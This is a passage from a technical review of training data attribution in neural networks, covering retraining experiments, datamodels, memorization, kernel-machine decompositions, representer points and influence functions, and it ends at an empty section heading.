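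When the initial parameters varied between runs, the p-value averaged 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs. A well-calibrated test averages 0.5 when there is no effect, so the test found no general effect of single photographs. An average above 0.5 suggests that the test is somewhat miscalibrated, so small differences between these figures mean little. When only the batch order varied, the average for the digits fell to 0.025, so most single digits had a consistent effect. The average rose to 0.79 with a vision transformer, a more complex network.

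Nguyen and colleagues found pairs with a clear effect in most of their experiments, but such pairs were rare. One image is a much larger share of a dataset of 150 images than of one with 50,000, so single images probably have even smaller effects in ordinary datasets.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) that the question is still meaningful despite such results. A dataset and a training method determine a range of possible networks, each with some probability, and deleting an example changes those probabilities. This effect is real but takes many training runs to detect. The deletion may also affect something other than the average prediction. In a small regression problem, deleting one point moved the average prediction the most, while deleting another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

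The causal claim then has to be that removing the neighbour changes the share of training runs that give this output, rather than that it changes the output itself. Suppose that 80% of runs label an image "cat" with the neighbour and 75% without it. It would take about 560 runs of each kind for that difference to be twice its standard error.

Using the same random choices for both runs in a pair can reduce the number of runs needed. The leave-one-out test in *LoRIF* (2026) did this with a small GPT-2 model and 1,024 training passages, but still needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 passages.

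### Datamodels

Deleting examples in bulk is more efficient, because each training run then provides information about every example. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For every test image, they recorded each network's margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They then fitted a linear formula, called a datamodel, to predict the margin from the list of training images used:

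predicted margin = θ₀ + sum of θᵢ over all training images i in the half

The weight θᵢ estimates how much including image i raises or lowers the margin. A penalty on the weights pushes many of them to zero.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the formula on new random halves of the training set, training 100 networks on each and averaging their margins. The correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. It was this high partly because they pooled easy and hard test images, but they also report a strong linear relationship for individual images. When they deliberately removed between 10 and 1,280 training images, chosen in various ways, the predicted and actual changes in margin had a correlation of 0.96.

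A datamodel uses no information about what the images look like, but the images with the largest positive weights usually resembled the test image and belonged to its class, while those with the most negative weights were often similar images from other classes. This is good evidence that resemblance is related to causal effect. It also means an explanation that shows only neighbours with the predicted label leaves out many of the influential images, as with the point −1 in the six-point example.

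### How many examples have to go

Ilyas and colleagues used the weights to estimate how many training images they would have to delete before networks, on average, misclassified a test image. For each of 300 test images, they deleted the training images with the largest weights and retrained. About half of the test images needed 250 deletions or fewer (0.5% of the training set), and a fifth needed fewer than 40. Changing the labels of chosen training images had a larger effect than deleting them, and 35 changes were enough for half of the test images.

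The training images to delete were also chosen by other methods, including distance in a network's representation space. Even with the best of these methods, more than 600 images had to be deleted per test image before a fifth of the test images were misclassified.

The result from Ilyas and colleagues is hard to reconcile with a real effect in Yadav and Chaudhuri's photographs, where deleting the single nearest neighbour changed a fifth of the labels. The two studies used different networks, but more importantly, Ilyas and colleagues averaged over many training runs, which removes most of the noise. The label changes that Yadav and Chaudhuri measured were probably mostly noise.

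The numbers of deletions are upper bounds, since deleting a smaller set might have the same effect. Ilyas and colleagues retrained further and confirmed that more than 90% of their estimates were large enough. But for most photographs, nobody has found a set as small as the three or five images that an explanation usually shows.

Redundancy is one reason. Suppose a training set contains five near-duplicates of a test image, and any one of them is enough for the network to get it right. Deleting one has no effect, but deleting all five changes the answer, so the causal claim is true of the group but not of any single image.

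Whether a datamodel detects this depends on the size of the random subsets. One of the five images makes a difference only when the other four are missing, which happens about 6% of the time when each subset is a random half of the training set (0.5⁴) and 66% of the time when it is a random tenth (0.9⁴). Ilyas and colleagues show a test image whose near-duplicates stood out when they trained models on tenths but not on halves. An example's causal effect therefore depends on which other examples are in the training set.

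### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers now use similar experiments to grade training data attribution, meaning any method that scores training examples by their contribution to an output. The usual grade is the linear datamodeling score:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, often half of it.
2. Train several networks on each subset and average their outputs for a test input.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the method's scores for the examples in it.
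4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
5. Average the correlation over many test inputs.

A score of 1 means the method always puts the subsets in the right order, and a score of 0 means its predictions are no better than chance.

Random variation between training runs is a problem even with this test. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) compared networks trained on different halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For a typical test image, the variance in output between networks trained on the same half was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of half.

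They also give a formula for how noise lowers the ordinary correlation, which applies approximately to the correlation between rankings. If λ is this ratio and R is the number of networks trained on each subset:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

When λ = 3.43, a perfect method would score only about 0.48 if one network is trained per subset, and 0.77 if five are. A low score may therefore be due to too little retraining, a poor method, or both. In two text tasks λ was much lower (0.19 and 0.39), perhaps because those networks all started from the same pretrained parameters.

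The CIFAR-10 ratio also gives a rough estimate of the effect of one image. If effects add up as they do in a datamodel, the variance due to the choice of half is about a quarter of the sum of the squared weights. With 50,000 images, the typical weight is then about 1/200 of the standard deviation of the noise. A near neighbour may have a much larger weight, but it would have to be far larger than typical for the effect to stand out from the noise in a single retraining.

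The score therefore gives little information about the effect of deleting a single example. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that the score drops sharply when each subset leaves out only one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues add that it concerns only average outputs, so it misses examples that mainly affect how much the outputs vary.

### The long tail

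Some test inputs do depend on a single training example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why this should happen in any accurate learner. His argument starts from the fact that a class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subgroups, such as different species photographed from different angles. A few subgroups are common and a great many are rare, which is what statisticians call a long tail. The argument then runs:

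1. A learner often can't classify a subgroup reliably until it has seen at least one member.
2. In a long-tailed dataset, many subgroups have exactly one member in the training set.
3. Some of these subgroups are common enough to turn up again in new data, and others are so rare that they almost never will.
4. One example is not enough to tell which kind of subgroup it came from.
5. To do well on the subgroups that will return, the learner therefore has to memorize the labels of all such examples, including useless ones.

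Feldman defines the memorization of a training example as the probability that the network labels it correctly after training with it, minus the same probability after training without it. A typical photograph of a bee has a value near 0, because the network can learn the label from other photographs of bees. An unusual photograph of a bee may have a value near 1.

A learner that doesn't memorize can make many more errors. Feldman considers 50,000 subgroups, where the second is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% would be the only members of their subgroups. With ten classes, the best possible learner would be wrong about 15% of the time, and the error rate of a learner that failed to fit those lone examples would be about 7 percentage points higher.

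This calculation assumes that memorizing an example helps a model predict the rest of that example's subgroup. This is plainly true of k-NN, and Feldman expects it to be true of neural networks partly because of Cohen and colleagues' comparison of the two. The assumption still had to be tested on real networks.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For each training image, they calculated the difference in accuracy on each test image between the networks trained on it and those trained without it. They kept pairs from the same class in which this difference was at least 15 percentage points and the training image had a memorization value of at least 0.25.

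| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in the pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of all test images | 0.3% | 8.9% | 2.9% |
| Test images with only one influential training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

To check these pairs, Feldman and Zhang removed every training image in them from CIFAR-100 and trained 100 new networks. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.5 percentage points, and nearly all of that drop came from the same 888 images, so the removed images had hardly helped with the other test images.

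Feldman and Zhang chose the pairs by their effects, without comparing the images, but the two images in a pair usually looked very similar. When the effect was more than 40 points, the images were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. For these test images, the most similar training example may well be a real cause of the network's decision.

This is the best evidence for the causal claim, though it covers a small minority of decisions. A difference of 15 points also leaves the answer unchanged in most training runs. Near-duplicates are partly an accident of how people collected the datasets. Ilyas and colleagues asked people to compare CIFAR-10 test images with the training images with the largest weights. For about 10% of the test images, most participants thought one of the training images showed the same scene.

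Memorization takes place mostly before the last layer. Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all the data, fixed every layer except the last, and repeated their measurements by retraining only the last layer on each subset. The number of training images with a memorization value above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. They still found 457 influential pairs, but the images in most of these pairs did not look alike. Retraining only the last layer would therefore miss most of the effects of deleting examples, because the deleted examples have already shaped the representations in the earlier layers.

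Networks that are less able to memorize their training data may benefit from an explicit memory. In *ResMem*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network, recorded its error on each training example, and used k-NN to predict its error on new inputs. Adding this correction to the network's output improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 and in text prediction. They suggest that the network learns the broad structure and the neighbours supply the details, much as people in the rule-plus-exception model remember the cases that break their rule. The neighbours do contribute to the combined system's output, but the improvement suggests that the network alone was not making full use of comparisons with them.

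### Image generators and patches

Experiments with image generators replace far more of the training data. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, trained pairs of diffusion models on sets of face photographs with no images in common. When the sets were small, each network reproduced faces from its training set. When each set had about 100,000 photographs, the two networks generated nearly the same face from the same noise, and that face was not a copy of any training image.

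Each network had therefore produced its face without any of the other's training images, including the ones nearest to that face, which means no particular photograph was necessary. But the two training sets came from the same collection, so this doesn't show that a network would still produce the face if all similar images were removed.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024) offer an account of where new images come from in *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models*. They start from the denoiser that makes the smallest possible error on its training set. Given a noisy image y, made by adding noise of standard deviation σ to an unknown training image, its best guess at the original is a weighted average of all the training images xᵢ:

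best guess = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−|y − xᵢ|² / 2σ²)

The ideal denoiser is an exemplar model whose weights on the training images fall off with distance, as similarity does in the generalized context model. As the noise decreases, nearly all the weight goes to one training image, so the ideal denoiser can only reproduce its training set, whereas real diffusion models trained on enough data generate new images.

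Kamb and Ganguli attribute the difference to two limits on convolutional networks, a common type of image network. Each part of the output depends only on a small surrounding patch of the input, and the network treats a patch much the same wherever it appears. The best denoiser under these limits compares each patch of the noisy image with patches from anywhere in the training images. Different parts of the picture can then draw on different training images, producing a new mosaic of their patches.

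Their formula has no trained parameters apart from a setting for patch size, which they adjusted to match the networks. It typically accounted for about 90% or more of the variation in the images that simple convolutional networks generated from the same noise. It matched the images less closely for networks with attention, which can combine information from distant parts of an image.

The mosaic account fits the result with faces, because two large sets of photographs can share no images and still contain very similar patches. It is also the most successful use of an exemplar model to predict a network's outputs in detail. But matching outputs don't prove that the network looks up and compares stored patches, and Barsalou made a similar argument about people. If the account is right, the whole training image nearest to a generated picture explains little about that picture, because adjacent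 patches in the picture may resemble parts of many different images.

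## Writing a trained network as a weighted sum over its training examples

Kamb and Ganguli's formula covers one kind of image generator, but Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived a formula for any differentiable model trained by gradient descent in very small steps. The trained model's output for a new input equals its output before training plus one term for each training example, which is a weight multiplied by the example's similarity to the new input. A model of this form is called a kernel machine.

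Domingos concludes that deep networks are approximately equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction". His result is the best theoretical argument for the process claim, since nearly every network in use learns by some form of gradient descent. The mathematics is sound, but the formula also holds for models that nobody would describe as comparing cases.

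### The derivation

Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, treated as a single number. Its gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast f(x) changes with each parameter in w. For each training example xᵢ, let ℓᵢ′ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output f(xᵢ). This derivative is negative when the output is too low and positive when it is too high.

1. With very small steps, gradient descent moves the parameters smoothly in the direction that reduces the total loss: dw/dt = −Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ ∇f(xᵢ).
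2. By the chain rule, the output for x changes at the rate df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dw/dt.
3. Substituting step 1 into step 2 gives df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ Kₜ(x, xᵢ), where Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ).
4. Integrating from the start of training to its end at time T gives f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ ℓᵢ′ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.
5. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt gives f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) P(x, xᵢ).

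Kₜ is the tangent kernel, and P, its total over training, is the path kernel. The tangent kernel measures how similar the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters are at x and xᵢ. It is large when a parameter change that raises the output for xᵢ also raises the output for x, and negative when such a change lowers the output for x. The inputs affect the kernel only through these gradients. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave, whose peaks are all close together in gradient space however far apart they are as inputs.

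The weight aᵢ(x) is minus the average of ℓᵢ′ over training, with more emphasis on moments when Kₜ(x, xᵢ) is large, so it depends on the input x. In an ordinary kernel machine, each example has one weight for all inputs, a difference Domingos acknowledges. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret and point out that the weights can be negative. In their view, the theorem really gives step 3, which says that the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine at each moment. The trained network is then the accumulated result of many kernel machines, each with its own weights and measure of similarity.

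### Two points on a straight line

A model with one parameter shows what the terms in the sum mean. Suppose we train f(x) = wx, with w starting at 0, using squared error on two examples: input 1 with target 1, and input 3 with target 3. Training brings w to 1, so the model learns to output its input.

The gradient of the output is x, so Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = x · xᵢ throughout training. Working out the integral in step 4 gives each example a contribution of x · xᵢ²/10, where 10 is 1² + 3². The table shows the result for an input of 1.2.

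| Training example | Distance from 1.2 | Contribution to the output | Output after deleting it and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.08 | 1.2 |

The nearest example contributes a tenth of the output, and an example nine times as far away contributes the other nine tenths. Neither contribution is a causal effect in the sense of the causal claim, because the model would learn the rule from either example alone. The formula is exactly true of the trained model, even though the model stores only a single number and neither of the examples.

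The contributions don't shrink with distance from the training examples either. For an input of 100, they are 10 and 90, which add up to the right answer. Domingos suggests that networks do badly far from their training data because kernel methods do, but whether kernel methods do badly there depends on the kernel.

Courtois and colleagues found a similar case in a real network. The network was given rows of 128 zeros and ones and had to work out, for each position, whether the number of ones so far was odd. They designed a convolutional network that could carry out the exact procedure with the right parameters, and trained it on 10,000 rows with ten ones each. Versions with enough units learned the procedure and had an error of about 10⁻⁷ on rows with twenty ones. Small changes to the design prevented this. With larger filters the network did not learn the task at all, and with extra layers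 it learned only an approximation, whose error rose from about 10⁻⁴ on rows with four ones to 10⁻² on rows with twenty.

If technical smoothness conditions are met, the derivation applies equally to the network that learned the procedure and the one that only approximated it. It also applies to Gray's transformers, which predicted a missing pattern that a wide range of similarity-based methods must get wrong. Because the formula fits all of these networks, it can't be used to tell which of them generalize by comparing cases.

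### An exact version for real training

Real training takes steps of finite size, so Domingos's formula is only approximately true of it. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed the approximation. During one step, the parameters move in a straight line, and the training gradients at the start of the step fix the direction. The test input's gradient, however, changes along the way. Averaging it over the line gives the exact change in output:

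change in f(x) during one step = −ε Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ · [average of ∇f(x) along the step] · ∇f(xᵢ)

Here ε is the step size, and both ℓᵢ′ and ∇f(xᵢ) are taken at the start of the step. Adding the changes over all steps gives the trained network's output. Bell and colleagues call the comparison between the averaged test gradient and the training gradient the exact path kernel.

They also show how to make the weights constant for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss, which is minus the log probability that the network gives to the correct label. If that log probability is treated as the output, the loss's derivative ℓᵢ′ is always −1. An example's influence still falls as the network learns it, but the kernel now accounts for this, because the gradient of a log probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1. Whether an example's weight depends on the input is therefore partly a choice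 about what to treat as the output. The result requires the network to give the same output for every input before training, so they set the last layer's parameters to zero.

On handwritten digits, sums that used only the gradient at the start of each training step matched the network poorly, while sums that averaged the gradient over 200 points along each step matched it closely. On a small artificial problem with three clusters of points, the exact sum reproduced the network's output to the limit of the computer's precision.

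On the artificial problem, Bell and colleagues found that the kernel values were higher further from the training data in most directions, and were not proportional to distance from the test point. Some points near the boundaries between classes counted for slightly more than others in their class. They suggest this is because, late in training, only the points that the network still gets wrong contribute to the gradient. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) generalizes the exact sum to other conditions, but the comparison is then no longer strictly a kernel.

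*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends Domingos's formula to training on random batches and to popular variants of gradient descent. The extended formula approximates the network's average output over the random choices of batch, and the error shrinks as the training steps get smaller. Momentum carries part of each update into later ones, so an example's effect continues after its own step but fades. Adam also rescales the steps for individual parameters, which changes how much each parameter counts in the similarity between two inputs. That similarity therefore depends on the training algorithm.

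The formula implies that training can change the output for an input only if the input's gradient overlaps with those of the training examples. Guo and colleagues give a simple example of a network with six units, each active only above a certain input value. One unit became active only above 2, but the training inputs went no higher than 1.98, so training never adjusted it. The network did worse on test inputs than one whose units had all been active in training.

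### Fixed kernels and learned kernels

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the tangent kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). They proved that the kernel of a standard feed-forward network stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. This happens because, with so many parameters, each has to move only slightly to fit the data. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) adds that, for a given type of network, the limiting kernel depends only on the number of layers.

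If Kₜ is a constant K, it can come out of the integral in step 4:

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where αᵢ = −∫ ℓᵢ′ dt

The weights no longer depend on x, so the network is an ordinary kernel machine apart from its starting output. The comparison with exemplar models is also substantive here, because the architecture fixes the measure of similarity before the network sees any labels. The measure cannot adapt to fit the labels, so the sum could predict new cases badly. The weights may still be negative, and the nearest example may contribute little.

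Networks of ordinary width learn features, meaning that training changes their internal representations and therefore their tangent kernel. Guo and colleagues note that the best of these networks outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts by a wide margin. To show the kernel changing, they compared the gradients of 100 handwritten digits, ten from each class, before and after training, and did the same with 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. Before training, gradients from different classes were often as similar as gradients from the same class. After training, similarity was high within classes and close to zero between them.

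They found the same on a problem with two classes of points, one on a circle of radius 1 and the other inside a disk of radius about 0.9. The 100 nearest points by Euclidean distance came from both classes, while the 100 nearest by gradient similarity came increasingly from one class as training went on. In an earlier version by Courtois and colleagues, the disk had a radius of 0.5, and the two kinds of neighbours looked much alike. The learned similarity thus differs most clearly from Euclidean distance when Euclidean distance does not separate the classes.

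This moves most of the explanation into the kernel. If a network labels a point B because the gradient at that point is similar to those at many B examples, we still have to explain the similarity, which came from training on the labels. A similar problem arose with Gray's transformers, where examples with the right label became nearest neighbours only after the network had computed the answer.

The terms in the sum are also not independent, because all the training examples together determine the path of the parameters, and therefore every value of Kₜ and ℓᵢ′ along it. Deleting one example removes its term and changes all the others, so its term doesn't measure the effect of deleting it.

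### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the training path altogether by decomposing only the last layer. Let h(x) be the representation that goes into the last layer, and let θ be that layer's weights for one class, so that the class's score is θ · h(x). Suppose the training loss is the average over n examples plus a penalty λ|θ|² on large weights. When training has fully converged, the gradient with respect to θ is zero:

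(1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ h(xᵢ) + 2λθ = 0

Solving for θ and multiplying by h(x) turns the score into a sum over training examples:

score = Σᵢ αᵢ h(xᵢ) · h(x), where αᵢ = −ℓᵢ′/(2λn)

Yeh and colleagues call αᵢ h(xᵢ) · h(x) the representer value of example i. Positive values raise the score and negative values lower it. With cross-entropy, αᵢ is proportional to the correct probability of the class for example i (1 or 0) minus the probability the network predicts. In the made-up case below, three training images determine the score for "cat", and 2λn is 1.

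| Training image | Network's probability of "cat" | Weight | Similarity to the input | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.99 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Cat | 0.60 | 0.40 | 6 | 2.40 |
| Dog | 0.30 | −0.30 | 5 | −1.50 |

The total is 1.00. The most similar image contributes least because the network already classifies it almost perfectly. Large contributions come from images that the network classifies poorly, including any with the wrong label, which makes the method useful for finding errors in data. When Yeh and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 40% of a set of car and horse photographs, ranking images by the size of their weights found about as many of the errors as influence functions did.

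The negative values can also be informative. One network mistook an antelope for a deer. Many of the training images that most lowered its "antelope" score showed antelopes alongside other animals and were labeled as the other animal. Yeh and colleagues treat these images as a cause of the mistake, which is plausible, but their evidence comes from the decomposition, not from retraining the network.

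The decomposition is exact only if training included the penalty and fully converged. For other networks, Yeh and colleagues retrain the last layer with the penalty to approximate the original outputs. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the original and reconstructed probabilities was almost 1. But most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mainly shows that the two versions chose the same labels.

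The method also takes the representations as given. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that it uses only the final layer's representation, whereas influence functions use the whole model. This is a serious gap, because Feldman and Zhang found that most memorization takes place before the last layer. An image can have a small representer value even if it strongly shaped the features that the network uses.

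In *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021) tested sums that include only a few training examples. For networks trained in the usual way, the short sum often gave a different label from the network. They got much better agreement, with comparable accuracy, by training the network and the sum together and penalizing the number of examples used. The tests used three small datasets and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

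### How well kernel surrogates match real networks

Computing the path kernel requires the network's parameters at every training step, which is impractical for large networks. Researchers instead use surrogates, which are simpler models that imitate the trained network. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes an approximate tangent kernel from the final parameters only and normalizes it to measure the angle between gradients. It then trains a linear model on each input's similarities to all the training examples.

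Kendall's rank correlation measures how similarly the surrogate and the network rank test inputs by the probability they assign to the correct class. If there are no ties, a value of 0.7 means that the two models put 85% of pairs of test inputs in the same order. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.88. The surrogate's accuracy ranged from about equal to the network's to 2.2 percentage points below it.

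This is a good match, but part of it results from the network's structure. Courtois and colleagues point out that when a network's last layer is linear, the gradient of its output contains the last representation. The output is therefore a linear function of the gradients, so a linear model based on them has a good chance of imitating the network regardless of how it works.

The table compares three of the kernels that Engel and colleagues tried. ResNet18 is an image network trained on CIFAR-10, and BERT is a language network trained here to judge whether sentences are grammatical. "Shared errors" measures how often the surrogate and the network gave the same wrong label to the same input.

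| Kernel | ResNet18, rank correlation | ResNet18, shared errors | BERT, rank correlation | BERT, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel, normalized | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Tangent kernel, not normalized | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Last-layer representations | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

Engel and colleagues prefer the normalized tangent kernel because of its rank correlations. But on BERT, the last-layer kernel reproduced more of the network's mistakes, so which surrogate is more faithful depends on the measure of faithfulness.

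The tangent kernel has a clearer advantage in a test where the cause of the network's decisions is known. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels to one target class. The network learned to give that label to any image with the square. They then flagged a test image as altered if at least three of its five most similar training images were altered. With the tangent kernel, this method caught every altered test image and almost never raised a false alarm. With last-layer representations, it caught only half of them, and over 98% of the images it flagged were unaltered. Gradient similarity can evidently find the group of examples behind a decision, but that group contained thousands of images, and the five retrieved were only a sample of it.

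The surrogates also show how much of an output a few examples account for. Each training example's contribution is its learned weight times its similarity to the input, plus an equal share of a constant. In every case that Engel and colleagues examined, the bulk of the training data determined the score. They conclude that showing the top few examples without the whole distribution of contributions is "potentially misleading". They think the contributions are spread evenly because of the normalization, so the spread is partly a product of their choice of kernel. But the normalized kernel also had the higher rank correlations, which is some reason to take the spread seriously.

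Dong and colleagues' results don't show that a few training examples carry most of the weight in a network's sum, though they seem to. With ten neighbours and the right layer of a ResNet18, their k-NN classifier was about as accurate on CIFAR-10 as the network itself, but k-NN gives every training image outside those ten a weight of zero by design. They also measured how accurate k-NN was, not how often it agreed with the network. On handwritten digits, k-NN was more accurate than the network at most layers, so the two must have disagreed on some images.

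Both studies used a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and both surrogates came close to the network's accuracy. One surrogate attributes a decision to 50,000 training images and the other to only ten, so we can't use accuracy to determine how many examples a decision depends on.

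## Influence functions and how they differ from nearest neighbours

Influence functions estimate the effect of deleting a training example without retraining the model. The terms of a kernel sum don't measure that effect. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to find the data points that most affect a fitted model, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

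### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimize R(θ), the average loss over n examples. Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on example z with respect to the parameters. Let H be the Hessian of R, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves around θ.

1. Give example z a little extra weight ε, so that training now minimizes R(θ) + ε·L(z, θ), where L is the loss on one example.
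2. At the new minimum the gradient is zero again. If the parameters have moved by a small amount Δ, the gradient of R has changed from 0 to about HΔ, so HΔ + εg(z) ≈ 0.
3. Solving for the move gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g(z).
4. The loss on a test input t changes by about g(t) · Δ = −ε g(t) · H⁻¹g(z).
5. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/n:

estimated rise in test loss after deleting z = (1/n) g(t) · H⁻¹g(z)

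A positive value means that z improved the model's performance on the test input, and a negative value means that z hurt it. To explain a prediction that may be wrong, one can calculate the test loss for the predicted label instead of the true one.

g(z) is the pull that z still has on the parameters at the end of training, and g(t) is the sensitivity of the test loss to each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts the pull into a change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training examples. In directions where the average loss curves steeply, even a small change would raise the loss on many of those examples, so the parameters hardly move. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same pull moves the parameters 100 times as far in the second direction.

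We can check the estimate's accuracy on a model that predicts the same number for every input. If we train it with half the squared error on the targets 0, 1 and 5, it predicts their average, 2. The gradient for the third example is 2 − 5 = −3 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula gives a change of −3/3 = −1 when this example is deleted, which would move the prediction to 1. Retraining without the example moves it to 0.5. For this model the estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with 50,000 examples it would be almost exact. The loss of a neural network has a much less regular shape, so a large dataset doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate.

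The formula also gives the right answer for the straight-line model f(x) = wx, where deleting either example changed nothing. That model fits both training examples exactly, so both gradients are zero, and so are both influences.

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang avoid computing the full matrix. They approximate H⁻¹g(t) once for each test input, using a series of fast multiplications, and then compute its dot product with the gradient of every training example.

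### The last layer

The link with nearest neighbours is exact if we consider only the parameters of a linear last layer. Let h be an example's representation at that layer. Let e be its error, the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct ones (1 for the true label and 0 for the rest). With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the weight that connects feature j to class c is e_c · h_j. The dot product of two gradients then splits into two factors:

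g(t) · g(z) = (e(t) · e(z)) × (h(t) · h(z))

Gradient similarity is therefore representation similarity multiplied by the match between the two errors.

With two classes and one score, the error is a single number. Its size is 1 minus the probability the network gives the correct label, and its sign depends on the label. Suppose two training examples have the same label and are equally close to an input. If the network gives that label a probability of 0.6 for one and 0.999 for the other, their errors are 0.4 and 0.001 in size, so the first weighs 400 times as much.

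In the made-up case below, the network predicts class A with probability 0.9 for an input, so the input's own error is 0.1. The example omits the Hessian for now.

| Training example's class | Representation similarity | Probability of its own label | Error size | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| A | 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
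| B | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

A display of nearest neighbours would show the first two examples as equally good explanations. Measured by gradient similarity, the first has almost no influence. The third is only a tenth as similar as the first but has 80 times as much influence, because the network still gets it wrong.

With more classes, the errors match best when the network makes the same confusion about both examples. Suppose that, for a picture of a cat, the network gives probabilities of 0.7 to "cat", 0.2 to "dog" and 0.1 to "fox". A training picture of a cat with 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog" has an error match of 0.20 with it. If the 0.4 goes to "fox" instead, the match is 0.16. For a training picture of a dog with 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", the match is −0.20.

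Putting the inverse Hessian back discounts whatever most training examples have in common. Suppose two features usually rise and fall together, so that the Hessian H has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). The representations (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a dot product of 6, which makes them look alike. With H⁻¹ between them, the product is −5.6, because each is unusually high in a different feature. Koh and Liang found this effect in a model that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so every training 7 seemed to help with a test 7 until they included the inverse Hessian, which showed that many were harmful.

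"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" compares two classifiers that both recognized a picture of a clownfish as a fish and not a dog. One was a kernel machine whose similarity measure falls off with pixel distance. It behaved much like a soft version of k-NN. Nearby fish mostly helped the prediction, nearby dogs mostly harmed it, and distant images had almost no influence. The other was Inception, a large image network, with only its last layer retrained. In this classifier, influence depended much less on pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs.

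Koh and Liang used a version of the formula to make invisible changes to training images that would reverse the network's answers. For 335 of the 591 test images that the network had originally classified correctly, changing just one of the 1,800 training images and retraining the last layer reversed the answer. Ambiguous or mislabelled training images were good targets because the network's error on them was large.

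### A neighbour can be well learned and still matter

Deleting a training example can have a large effect even when its influence is near zero. Suppose a two-class model with a penalty on large weights has one training example whose representation has nothing in common with the others. The model gives that example's label a probability of 0.999. According to the formula, deleting the example would lower that probability only to about 0.998. It would actually fall to 0.5, because the model would have nothing else from which to learn the label. The same would happen for a test input identical to the example.

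The formula is inaccurate here because it estimates the effect of deleting an example by extrapolating from a tiny reduction in its weight. The model can offset a tiny reduction almost completely, but not a deletion. This case resembles the near-duplicates that Feldman and Zhang found, where removing one training image often changed the answer. Influence functions may therefore miss some of the neighbours that are most plausibly causes.

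### Comparing the estimates with retraining

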